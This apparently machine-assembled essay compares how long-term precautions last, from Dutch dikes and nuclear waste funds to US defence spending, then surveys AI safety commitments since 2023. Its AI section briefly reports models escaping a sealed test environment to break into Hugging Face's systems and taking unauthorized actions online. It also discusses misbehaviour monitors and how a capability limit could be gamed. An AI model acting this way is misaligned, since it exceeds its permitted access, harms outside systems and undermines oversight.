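Small differences in the yearly risk of repeal add up. If a programme has a 5% chance of ending each year, and the years are independent, its chance of lasting 30 years is 0.95^30, or about 21%. If the yearly risk is 1%, its chance of lasting that long is about 74%.

Real programmes seem to move from the higher rate towards the lower one as they age. For *After Enactment* (2010), the political scientists Berry, Burden and Howell tracked the domestic programmes that the US government created between 1971 and 2003. Their colleague Eric Patashnik summarized the result in an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank. A programme has a 4–5% yearly chance of "mutating or dying" in its first decade, and about 1% after that. Taking the higher figure, its chance of reaching the age of 30 intact is

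0.95^10 × 0.99^20 ≈ 0.49.

Programmes were also more likely to die or change when the party that had created them lost ground in Congress.

Older programmes may be less likely to end because they have gained defenders, but the same pattern would appear if the weaker programmes simply ended first. Suppose half of all programmes have a 9% chance of ending each year, the other half have a 1% chance, and neither rate ever changes. The average risk starts at 5%. After 30 years, only 6% of the high-risk programmes are left, compared with 74% of the low-risk ones, so the average risk among the survivors has fallen to 1.6%.

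In *Persistence in Policy*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff measured how much passing a policy affects whether it is in force decades later. He collected more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on since 1900, each decided by less than 2.5 percentage points. Whether such a vote ends at 49.5% or 50.5% is close to chance, so the policies that barely failed show roughly what would have happened to the ones that barely passed if they had failed too. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed.

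The losers did most of their catching up in the first few decades. They can catch up faster where campaigners keep trying. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (2023) finds that places that narrowly rejected funding to preserve open land often reversed that decision.

Freitas-Groff thinks that policies last mainly because people stop paying attention to them. He found no sign that voters changed their minds once a policy was in place, or that policies gained support over time, and policies that attracted more public interest were less likely to last. The pandemic grants seem to be the opposite case, since they shrank while few people were paying attention. The difference is probably that a law stays in force until someone repeals it, while a yearly budget tends to shrink if nobody acts to maintain it.

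Legal survival is also the weakest measure of whether a precaution has lasted. Haselswerdt (2014) points out in *The Lifespan of a Tax Break* that later politicians can also leave a programme "underfunded or defunded". In 1995, Congress stopped funding its own Office of Technology Assessment, whose study of nuclear war had been frank about civil defence, and the office closed. But Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the office, so a study of legal survival would still count it as surviving.

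### American military spending, 1950 to 1999

The US military during the Cold War is the largest example of a country paying for decades to prevent something. Its main purpose was to deter a Soviet attack, and if deterrence worked, no attack would come. The White House budget office's *Historical Tables* give national defence spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the country's total output. The figures here are rounded to the nearest half percentage point.

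| Fiscal year | Share of GDP | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 5% | Before the Korean War |
| 1953 | 14% | Last year of the Korean War |
| 1960 | 9% | After the first Soviet satellites |
| 1965 | 7% | Start of the large build-up in Vietnam |
| 1968 | 9% | Peak of the Vietnam War |
| 1975 | 5.5% | Better relations with the Soviet Union |
| 1979 | 4.5% | Before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan |
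| 1986 | 6% | Peak of President Reagan's build-up |
| 1991 | 4.5% | Collapse of the Soviet Union |
| 1999 | 3% | Low point after the Cold War |

American military spending was about 1.6 times as large in 1990 as in 1960, after inflation, even though its share of output fell from about 9% to 5%. Output had grown to about 2.9 times its 1960 level, and 2.9 × 5/9 is about 1.6. A constant level of spending takes a shrinking share of a growing economy, which helps explain why the country could sustain this commitment for so long.

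A visible rival seems to have mattered most. In April 1950, NSC-68, a secret paper by US officials, urged President Truman to greatly expand the armed forces. He put it aside because of the cost and planned to spend about $13 billion on the military in the next fiscal year. After North Korea invaded the South in June, Congress approved about $48 billion. Soviet bomb tests and satellites, and crises over Berlin and Cuba, then kept the threat visible, whereas there are no such reminders of the threat from a virus between pandemics.

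Even so, public support for defence spending rose and fell. In Gallup's polls, about half of Americans said in late 1969 that the country was spending too much on defence, and about half said in early 1981 that it was spending too little. Defence spending halved as a share of GDP between 1968 and 1979, while the Soviet Union was catching up with the United States in nuclear missiles. Spending followed wars and the public mood at least as closely as it followed Soviet strength.

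Jobs are the other usual explanation. Military bases and weapons factories employed people in nearly every state, and contractors made sure that politicians knew it. The makers of the B-1 bomber had suppliers in 48 states. President Carter cancelled the aircraft in 1977, but work on the test planes continued, and Reagan revived the programme in 1981. Congress also passed a law in 1977 that slowed base closures so much that the Pentagon closed no major bases for about a decade.

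But local jobs explain less than the story of the B-1 suggests. In *Parochialism, Policy, and Constituency Constraints* (1990), the political scientist James Lindsay found that lawmakers' general views on defence predicted congressional votes on nuclear weapons programmes much better than what their districts stood to gain. The end of the Cold War is also a useful test, because the rival disappeared while the factories and their workers were still there. Between 1990 and 1998, military spending fell by roughly a quarter after inflation, and active-duty forces shrank from about 2 million people to 1.4 million.

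Local interests slowed some of the cuts. To close bases, Congress first had to set up an independent commission whose list it could only accept or reject as a whole, so that no member could rescue an individual base. Congress used this commitment device (an arrangement that makes it harder to change course later) to stop paying for the bases.

A frightening enemy was not enough to keep a precaution going. American civil defence faced the same rival as the military in the same years, but even in fiscal 1962, its best year, its budget was only about 1/250 of the roughly $52 billion the country spent on defence. Missiles and aircraft carriers employed many people every year, reassured allies and were useful in smaller conflicts, which shelters did not offer.

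### Dutch flood defence since 1953

On the night of 31 January 1953, a North Sea storm broke the dikes in the south-west of the Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. Within three weeks the government appointed a committee of experts, which recommended closing off most of the sea inlets in the area. The work, known as the Delta Works, took until 1997.

The committee also asked how high a dike should be, and a mathematician, David van Dantzig, gave it an answer that still shapes Dutch policy. A dike should rise until another centimetre would cost as much as it saves. In simplified form, suppose that raising a dike by a metre costs k, that money costs r a year in interest, and that each metre makes a flood ten times less likely. If a flood would do damage V, the best yearly chance of flooding is

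p = k × r / (2.3 × V),

where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. With invented figures of €500 million for k, 3% for r and €50 billion for V, p is about 0.00013, or one flood in 7,700 years. For the most populated stretch of coast, the committee chose a water level that the sea should exceed only once in 10,000 years.

Under the formula, a fixed standard can go out of date. If the country behind the dike becomes twice as rich, V doubles and the optimal chance of flooding falls by half. A government could therefore meet the same standard for fifty years while its protection fell further and further below the optimal level.

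For four decades these standards were government policy without a general law behind them. In early 1995 the rivers rose so high that the authorities evacuated about 250,000 people, though the main dikes held. After this near miss, an act of 1996 put the standards into law and required regular inspections. These found that by 2011 about a third of the dikes and dams did not meet the standard. That is embarrassing for a country known for its flood defenses, but few of the precautions described so far have been measured this way, and American officials, for example, can't say how many states could handle a pandemic.

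Parliament replaced the standards in 2017. By 2050, everyone who lives behind a dike should have at most a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of dying in a flood, and some places get more protection because a flood there would kill many people or do great economic damage. According to a 2026 programme summary by the Deltaprogramma, the national programme for flood protection and water supply, 80% of people had this basic level in 2020 and 83% will have it by 2030. That leaves 17 points for the following twenty years, so the pace would have to rise from 0.3 points a year to 0.85. (Progress may speed up by itself, because people count as protected only when the work on their dikes is complete.)

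#### The fund and the commissioner

The Dutch added two more arrangements around 2010, after Hurricane Katrina had reminded them of their own flood risk. A Delta Fund sets aside national money for water projects many years ahead, and a Delta Commissioner proposes a programme for using it. The commissioner can't order spending, and ministers can ignore the advice, but they have to do so publicly. The Water Act requires the cabinet to explain how it has taken the advice into account, and the cabinet sends the programme to parliament on budget day with the Delta Fund's budget, according to a ministry memo published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official publications service.

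The Dutch government keeps extending the Delta Fund. In 2016, for example, it added two years, extending the fund to 2030 (Delta Programme, *Delta Fund continued up to and including 2030*, 2016). This gives planners some confidence that money will be available when a dike project of ten years or more reaches its expensive stage.

The items listed in Rijksfinanciën's *Water Fund* add up to about €1.12 billion for 2018. Rijksfinanciën's items for 2021 add up to €1.22 billion, but the amount for flood protection fell from €527 million to €519 million while prices rose. The total was €2.1 billion in 2026 and will be the same in 2027, according to an answer to parliament in Officiële bekendmakingen. The fund has grown much faster than prices over the past few years.

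The Netherlands as a whole spends far more than the fund provides. DutchNews' *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (2026) puts the total for flood defences, fresh water and climate adaptation at just over €11 billion a year, or about 1% of GDP. Much of the money outside the fund comes from 21 regional water boards. The boards, some of which date from the Middle Ages, hold elections, raise their own taxes and pay half the cost of the main programme for strengthening dikes. A finance minister looking for savings can't simply take over their income, and a board can't easily spend it on schools or hospitals.

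Costs have still grown faster than the budget. In 2014 officials estimated that 1,500 kilometres of flood defences needed strengthening by 2050, and by 2023 the estimate was 2,000, according to NL Times' *Netherlands needs up to €33 billion to shore up flood defenses* (2023). They expected to need between €15.7 billion and €32.9 billion and had set aside €12.6 billion. For the whole programme, the Delta Programme's *Delta Fund* once projected €27.4 billion in funding and €30.8 billion in costs. The Delta Programme's *Choosing, sharing and adapting* has since put the figures at about €29 billion and €38 billion for 2015 to 2050, which raises the shortfall from €3.4 billion to about €9 billion.

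Some of the strain comes from ageing structures. *Prioritering en perspectief Mobiliteits- en Deltafonds* (1848.nl, 2026), a Dutch cabinet letter of October 2026, explains that the steel and concrete of the 1950s, 60s and 70s now need renewing. The minister told the lower house of parliament that replacing the pumps and sluices at IJmuiden alone will cost between €1.4 billion and €2.3 billion. Swiss shelter owners have the same problem on a smaller scale. When one generation builds most of a country's protection, it wears out at about the same time, and a later generation has to decide whether to pay for its replacement.

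The fund protects this decision from ordinary politics less well than its admirers suggest. Envisioning's *The Delta Programme and its fund* credits it with keeping water money out of yearly budget fights. But in November 2026 the commissioner, Co Verdaas, complained to members of parliament that he shouldn't have to lobby for the billions the country will need, as Drimble's *Deltacommissaris laakt lobbyen voor budget grote waterwerken* (2026) reports. Earmarking protected the fund's total, but money can still move between purposes within it. According to a member of parliament's question quoted in Karremans's *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Kostić over de prioritering* (2026), the government plans to start taking money in 2033 from a programme for restoring nature in large lakes and rivers, and to shift €567 million to repairing concrete structures.

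#### Flood protection compared with fresh water

The Delta Programme is also responsible for making the country resilient to water shortages, and it has done much worse at this than at flood protection, although both tasks have the same commissioner and fund. The programme's own gauges show 82% progress on flood protection and about 10% on fresh water, with a large margin of uncertainty. *Zorgen over zoetwater* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026), a report by the national court of audit, found that nearly three-quarters of the 2015–2021 freshwater measures it examined had run late. Its English summary, *Implementation of freshwater measures delayed* (Netherlands Court of Audit, 2026), recommends more specific objectives and more realistic planning.

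The law sets how likely a flood may be at each stretch of dike, but there is no equally clear figure for how often a farmer may run out of water. That probably explains some of the gap, because inspectors need a clear standard to fail something. It can't explain all of it, because most of the 82% was in place before the present programme began, and people in the Netherlands already know that floods kill.

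A legal target doesn't help much if there is no penalty for missing it. In 2015 Britain passed a law that set foreign aid at 0.7% of national income. In 2021 the government cut aid to 0.5% without repealing the law, which only requires ministers to explain a missed target to Parliament. The Dutch flood standards have stronger support from inspections, a dedicated programme to repair whatever fails, and the millions of people who live below sea level.

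### Two nuclear waste funds

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Most experts favour burying it deep in stable rock, which costs billions and brings hardly any benefit to the people who pay. In the 1980s, Finland and the United States decided to make electricity producers cover the cost. Both collected the money, but only Finland has built a repository.

Finland's law works as follows:

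1. Producers are responsible for their own waste, from the reactor to the final burial.
2. Each year the government estimates what it would cost to deal with all the waste that exists so far.
3. Producers pay into a state fund until it covers that amount. If the estimate falls, they get money back.
4. Producers can borrow back a large part of what they have paid in, but they have to put up security for it.

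If a producer went bankrupt, the state would already hold the money, or a claim to it, for the waste the company left behind. Electricity prices include the cost, and parliament doesn't have to approve it each year.

In 1983 the Finnish government set a timetable for burying spent nuclear fuel, with a site chosen by 2000 and burial starting in 2020. Posiva, the nuclear producers' joint company, picked Olkiluoto, an island in the municipality of Eurajoki that already had two reactors. The municipality could have refused, but its council voted 20 to 7 in favour in 2000, and parliament agreed the next year by 159 to 3. In 2004 Posiva began digging the tunnels, called Onkalo, which are more than 400 metres underground. It started a trial run with empty canisters in 2024. The plan was then four decades old and several years late, which is a good record for a project of this kind.

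In the United States, the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 charged producers a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, a fifth of it nuclear, paid about

10,000 × 0.2 × $0.001 = $2 a year.

Hardly anyone noticed the fee, and it raised around $750 million a year. In return, the government promised to start taking the waste by 31 January 1998.

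The federal government has never taken any spent fuel from power plants for permanent burial. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 called for comparing several sites, but in 1987 Congress told officials to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power plants and, at the time, very little influence. Nevada fought the plan for more than twenty years. Harry Reid, one of its senators, became Senate majority leader in 2007, and Barack Obama campaigned against the site before becoming president. Funding ended in 2011. No one had shown the site to be dangerous, and the safety staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later found that the design met most of the technical requirements.

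The Nuclear Waste Fund was never short of money. It contains more than $40 billion, but under American budget rules the fees paid into it counted as ordinary federal income, which made the deficit look smaller. Spending them required a yearly vote and counted against the same limits as other programmes, so Congress had to cut a dollar elsewhere for every dollar it spent from the fund. The fees therefore kept coming in for years whether or not the government did any work. In 2014 a court made the government stop charging them because it no longer had a plan for the waste.

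By then the producers had sued over the broken promise. They have won more than $10 billion in damages, which taxpayers cover from a separate account because a court ruled that the fund may not be used to pay them. The American fund is one of the most durable precautions anywhere if judged by its legal existence and its money, but it has done almost none of what it was meant to do.

Finland probably succeeded mainly for reasons other than how it collected the money. The waste producers controlled the project and had a strong interest in finishing it, because a government asked to approve a new reactor wants to know where the waste will go. Parliament approved a new reactor at Olkiluoto in 2002, a year after it approved the repository. The local veto mattered too. Eurajoki, the host municipality, was familiar with nuclear power, collected property tax from the plants and could refuse the repository.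 Nevada also had a veto, but Congress could override it and did so in 2002. Finland is also a small country with plenty of old, stable rock, and its people trust their authorities more than Americans do.

### How a policy gains or loses defenders

Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the way a policy, once in place, creates supporters or opponents who affect whether it survives. Paul Pierson set out the main mechanisms in *When Effect Becomes Cause* (1993). A policy can give people money, which gives them both a reason and the means to organize. It can change what they believe and expect. It can also lead them to make plans that would be expensive to undo, as the Dutch dikes have done. Millions of people have bought homes on land that would flood without protection, and each new house adds to what would be lost if that protection were abandoned.

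Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) applied this to reforms that served the general public at the expense of particular groups. After the United States stopped regulating air fares in 1978, airlines rebuilt their routes and fleets around competition, and Congress abolished the agency that had set the fares, so going back would have been difficult. The tax reform of 1986 removed many special deductions in return for lower rates, but it left lobbyists and committees as they were, and Congress soon began adding new deductions.

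A policy can also create opponents. In 1988 Congress gave older Americans better insurance against very large medical bills and made the wealthier among them pay a surcharge for it. They objected so strongly that Congress repealed the law the next year. Most of the people it protected would never have had such bills, so, as with almost every precaution, they saw a certain cost and an uncertain benefit.

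Having beneficiaries doesn't guarantee survival, either. Scheffler (2024), in a law review article on the Affordable Care Act of 2010, notes that Congress and the courts have since removed or weakened several of the act's most important parts, some with little public notice. In 2013 Congress repealed one of them, a long-term care insurance program, before it had paid any benefits, so it had no recipients to defend it. Scheffler traces such losses partly to compromises that helped the law pass but made it easier to undo.

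Precautions in general have a serious problem finding defenders among the people they protect. The people whom a repository will protect in the year 5000 can't lobby for it now, and someone whose life a dike saved last winter doesn't know it. Those who do organize are mostly paid from the budget, such as contractors, inspectors, host towns and health departments. They are useful allies when that budget is under threat, but wanting the spending to continue is not quite the same as wanting the precaution to work. American defence contractors, for example, would defend a bomber more eagerly than spare parts for it.

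Benefits in ordinary years give people a reason to keep an arrangement they would otherwise forget, as with the Dutch water boards, which drain fields and control water levels every day. But these benefits carry a similar risk, because an organisation can outlast the precaution it was meant to maintain. America's local civil defence offices survived because they also dealt with storms, while the fallout shelters decayed.

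Freitas-Groff found no sign that policies build their own support, which is hard to square with the evidence above. The types of policy studied may explain part of the difference. Many of the laws in his data were rules that provided no regular payments, whereas the classic examples of feedback, such as state pensions, send money to millions of people every month. A safety rule looks more like the policies he studied. If so, it will last as long as few people care enough to attack it, which makes a rule that costs a powerful industry a lot more vulnerable than one that costs little.

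### What the surviving cases leave out

Studying only long-lived commitments to find what they have in common creates a selection problem. Patashnik argues that people think government programmes are immortal because they look at the survivors. Suppose 100 countries adopt a precaution, half of them with an earmarked fund, and each has a 5% chance of dropping it every year, with or without a fund. After 30 years, about 21 precautions remain, ten or eleven of them with funds. A researcher who studied only those ten or eleven could make a persuasive case that the funds made them last, even though the funds had no effect.

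Comparisons between a success and a failure that shared something important are more informative. In the Netherlands, the same commissioner is responsible for flood protection and fresh water. Two countries charged their electricity producers for burying waste, and the same Congress paid for missiles but refused to pay for shelters. Each pair had similar funding or a shared office, but very different results. However, the cases within each pair differ in several ways, and three pairs are too few to show how much each difference mattered.

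The American, Dutch and Finnish successes are also easier cases than they first appear, because none is a good example of a society paying for decades without a visible payoff. Much of what the United States bought in the Cold War was visible every year as weapons, jobs and influence over allies. Dutch taxpayers can see the dikes they paid for. Finland's producers had their next reactor to consider. The American waste fee probably comes closest, and people paid it for 31 years because it was too small to notice.

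Finally, a precaution can outlast the danger it was meant to address. In 1954 Congress decided to subsidize American wool, partly because the army needed it for uniforms. The subsidy also covered mohair, which comes from goats. The army turned to synthetic fabrics, and wool came off the official list of strategic materials around 1960, but ranchers, who were organized and benefited every year, kept receiving the payments until the mid-1990s. Congress restored some of them in 2002.

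Governments can guard against this by reviewing a commitment regularly, but each review is also a chance to abandon something still worth having. If a sound programme is reviewed every six years, with a 10% risk of being wrongly ended each time, its chance of surviving five reviews is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The Dutch have reduced that risk by limiting what the review decides. Every six years, officials and researchers reconsider each region's plans in the light of new evidence (Deltaprogramma, 2026), while the duty to protect people stays in the law unless parliament changes it. The latest review concluded that continuing on the present course was not an option, and Verdaas used it to ask for spending to at least double, to 2% of GDP.

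## What has happened to AI safety commitments since 2023

Dutch law sets a minimum strength for dikes, so inspectors can fail one that falls short. No such standard exists for AI, and most of the safety commitments that governments and companies have made date only from 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a political issue. Since then, they have dropped or softened several promises to hold back dangerous models, but they have also accepted more duties to publish safety plans, report accidents and give outsiders access.

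### How much companies spend on safety

The most direct estimate comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It sorted the computing power, or compute, that its AI research and development used between 13 and 20 July 2026, and put safety work at about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If all the rest went to capability, the safety tax that week was

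6 / 94 ≈ 6.4%.

A rival with the same budget and no safety work could therefore spend about 6% more on capability. This figure comes from one company, which sorted the data itself. It covers a single week, whereas Cotton-Barratt's ratio counts everything spent so far. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic added that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers agreed to slow down together.

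OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published a figure that looks much larger but measures something else. In August 2026 it described a new system that monitors its riskiest training and testing for signs that a model is misbehaving. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the system adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers, and that OpenAI says it won't bill customers for this. If the system covered half of the company's compute, it would add about 10% to the total. The overhead varies a lot between tasks, according to Liu (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

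Counting people gives a lower number. Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. About 200 of the safety staff worked at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The employee total includes salespeople and lawyers, who do neither safety nor capability research, and the safety count leaves out engineers who work on safety some of the time.

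*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tried to track the trend by having an AI model sort the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic. But Anthropic may have more products to write about than it did in 2023, and counting posts doesn't measure effort, since a post can represent a week's work or a year's.

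The estimates vary mostly because people disagree about what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do harm and also easier to sell. Suppose a company spends 6% of its compute on research that serves only safety, 10% on monitoring and security, and 15% on training that serves both purposes. Its safety share is then 6%, 16% or 31%, depending on the definition.

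The choice of definition would matter much more if a law depended on it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a way to sort compute so that governments or companies could cap the part used to make models more capable. They assume companies would relabel their work to get around the cap, and so prefer counting some harmless work as capability work to letting capability work pass as safety work.

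An AI developer can devote more compute to safety without slowing its capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and paying customers. If the extra safety compute comes out of the customers' share, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. In Gan's baseline, shifting this compute early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk at full speed is assumed to be lower. Cutting capability research as well improves these results by less than a percentage point. The results depend on how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured. Customers who get slower service might also move to a rival.

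### Governments: an order revoked and three state laws

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first broad American attempt to oversee advanced AI. It required companies training very large models, those using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, to tell the government about the training and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued. Presidents can issue executive orders, and revoke their predecessors' orders, without asking Congress.

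The G7, a group of seven large democracies, also changed how it talks about AI. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) traces the group's statements from 2016, when leaders mostly welcomed AI as a source of growth. In 2023 the G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct that covers tests for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves. Its 2025 *Statement on AI for Prosperity* doesn't contain the word "safety", and its main concerns are power grids and people missing out on the technology.

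What governments say is weak evidence of what they do, though. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025 and said it would no longer work on bias, but the institute kept testing models. In August 2026 the institute reported that new models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during a routine test, according to Liu. More governments have set up such institutes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that such safety infrastructure is growing but not keeping up with the spread of AI, which would be a case of policy drift.

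American states have gone further, although their first attempts failed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it targeted models based on their size rather than how risky their use was. A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days.

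New York followed a similar path. The RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 had a ban like the one in SB 1047 and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Hochul negotiated changes before she signed it, and the final law has no such ban. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That maximum fine equals about eleven minutes of Anthropic's revenue, which Liu puts at more than $11.5 billion for the second quarter of 2026.

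Illinois added a stronger check in July 2026 with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the audit requirement as the first in any state (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An audit addresses whether a precaution works, the hardest of the four measures, but its value will depend largely on what auditors are allowed to see.

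In the first half of 2025, before any governor had signed the three laws, Congress considered a multi-year ban on most state AI laws that could have blocked all three. The proposal included no federal law to replace the state laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

The federal government has returned to the subject through a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia) signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among its terms. The accord mentions possible future laws only vaguely (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding". One of his advisers treated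 the matter as settled, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord "a start".

### Companies: promises to stop

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and each higher level required stricter safeguards. If a model's abilities got ahead of the safeguards, Anthropic would pause training until the safeguards caught up. Sarah Myers West, who helps run a research group critical of the industry, described the pledge in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers* as meaning that if the company couldn't keep its tools safe, "they would stop building them".

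The policy did change Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under its third safety level, with tighter security and filters, because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause whatever rivals did. Anthropic now lists the measures it will take alone separately from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It also publishes regular reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals. It gave three main reasons for the change:

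1. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the thresholds did less than the company had hoped to persuade others that the risk was real.
2. Governments had become more hostile to regulation, so a general rule that would bind rivals too looked unlikely.
3. One company probably couldn't meet the requirements at the highest levels by itself. Keeping a model safe from a foreign government's spies, for example, might require help from its own government.

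Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace.

Critics answered that a promise to stop matters only if the company keeps it when stopping would be expensive. A leading developer will nearly always have a rival close behind, so a promise that depends on rivals may never apply. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Time magazine that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm. NASA came to accept burnt O-rings in a similarly gradual way.

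Anthropic's third reason is fairly convincing. Its argument about rivals is less convincing, because it already had reckless competitors in mind in 2023. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made their own promises partly conditional on other developers.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
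|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
| First version | September 2023 | December 2023 | May 2024 |
| What triggers stricter safeguards | Until 2026, fixed safety levels; now mainly the company's own risk reports | A model reaching "High" or "Critical" ability in areas such as cyberattacks | A model reaching a "critical capability level" in areas such as cyberattacks |
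| If rivals are less careful | Some measures are only recommendations for the whole industry (2026) | It may relax its requirements, but must say so publicly and stay more protective than the rival (2025) | Its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures (2025) |

OpenAI's framework faced a serious test in the summer of 2026. In July, models that OpenAI was evaluating for hacking skills escaped their sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. On 7 August, a new model called Astra did so well in tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The 2025 version of the framework required the company to halt development of a Critical model until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

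OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced the slowdown on 18 August, with the largest planned training run still on hold. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company was also moving resources towards safety. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and described the extra safeguards needed for its release.

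The pause was costly and came at a bad time. Liu reports that investors were already disappointed with OpenAI's growth and that its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a single quarter. But two weeks is only about 4% of a year, and sceptics pointed out that outsiders can't tell whether a company paused for safety or because a training run was going badly. OpenAI's earlier conduct looks worse. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

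Companies also differ a good deal in how much they do. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic earned the highest overall grade even after dropping its pledge, and OpenAI led on assessing risks. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and its reviewers judge mostly what companies disclose. But a ranking at least makes it embarrassing to fall behind.

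Outsiders now see more of what happens inside AI companies. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups, including METR, that would examine its models and monitoring from inside the company. Anthropic has a similar arrangement, which METR used to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it wanted to keep rivals from using it, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment without seeing most of the evidence behind it.

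### The proposals of late 2026

These commitments all concern how carefully companies build AI. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of two leading companies also began calling for restraint, meaning deliberately slowing, limiting or halting the development of more capable models.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that progress had become so fast that safety work needed time to catch up. Less than four weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it saw no need to slow down. The essay called for outside evaluators inside every company, for democratic governments and industry to control the pace together, and for talks with China. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would also limit how far AI may take over the work of improving itself. Amodei still rejects a full pause because he thinks it would be infeasible and would let authoritarian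 states get ahead. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* likewise supports the state disclosure laws but argues that transparency is no longer enough.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026).

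Such a limit needs a measure of ability, and they suggested perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next words probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that always gives the right word a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a one-in-two chance has a perplexity of 2. Better models score lower, so the agreement would set a minimum that no company's models could go below until everyone had adequate safeguards. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and tends to fall steadily as companies train larger models on more text.

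Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and would be easy to game. It would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at, say, breaking into computers without making it any better at predicting text. Companies could then keep to the limit while their models became more dangerous. The agreement would become less adequate over time, like a flood standard that stays fixed while more houses are built behind the dike.

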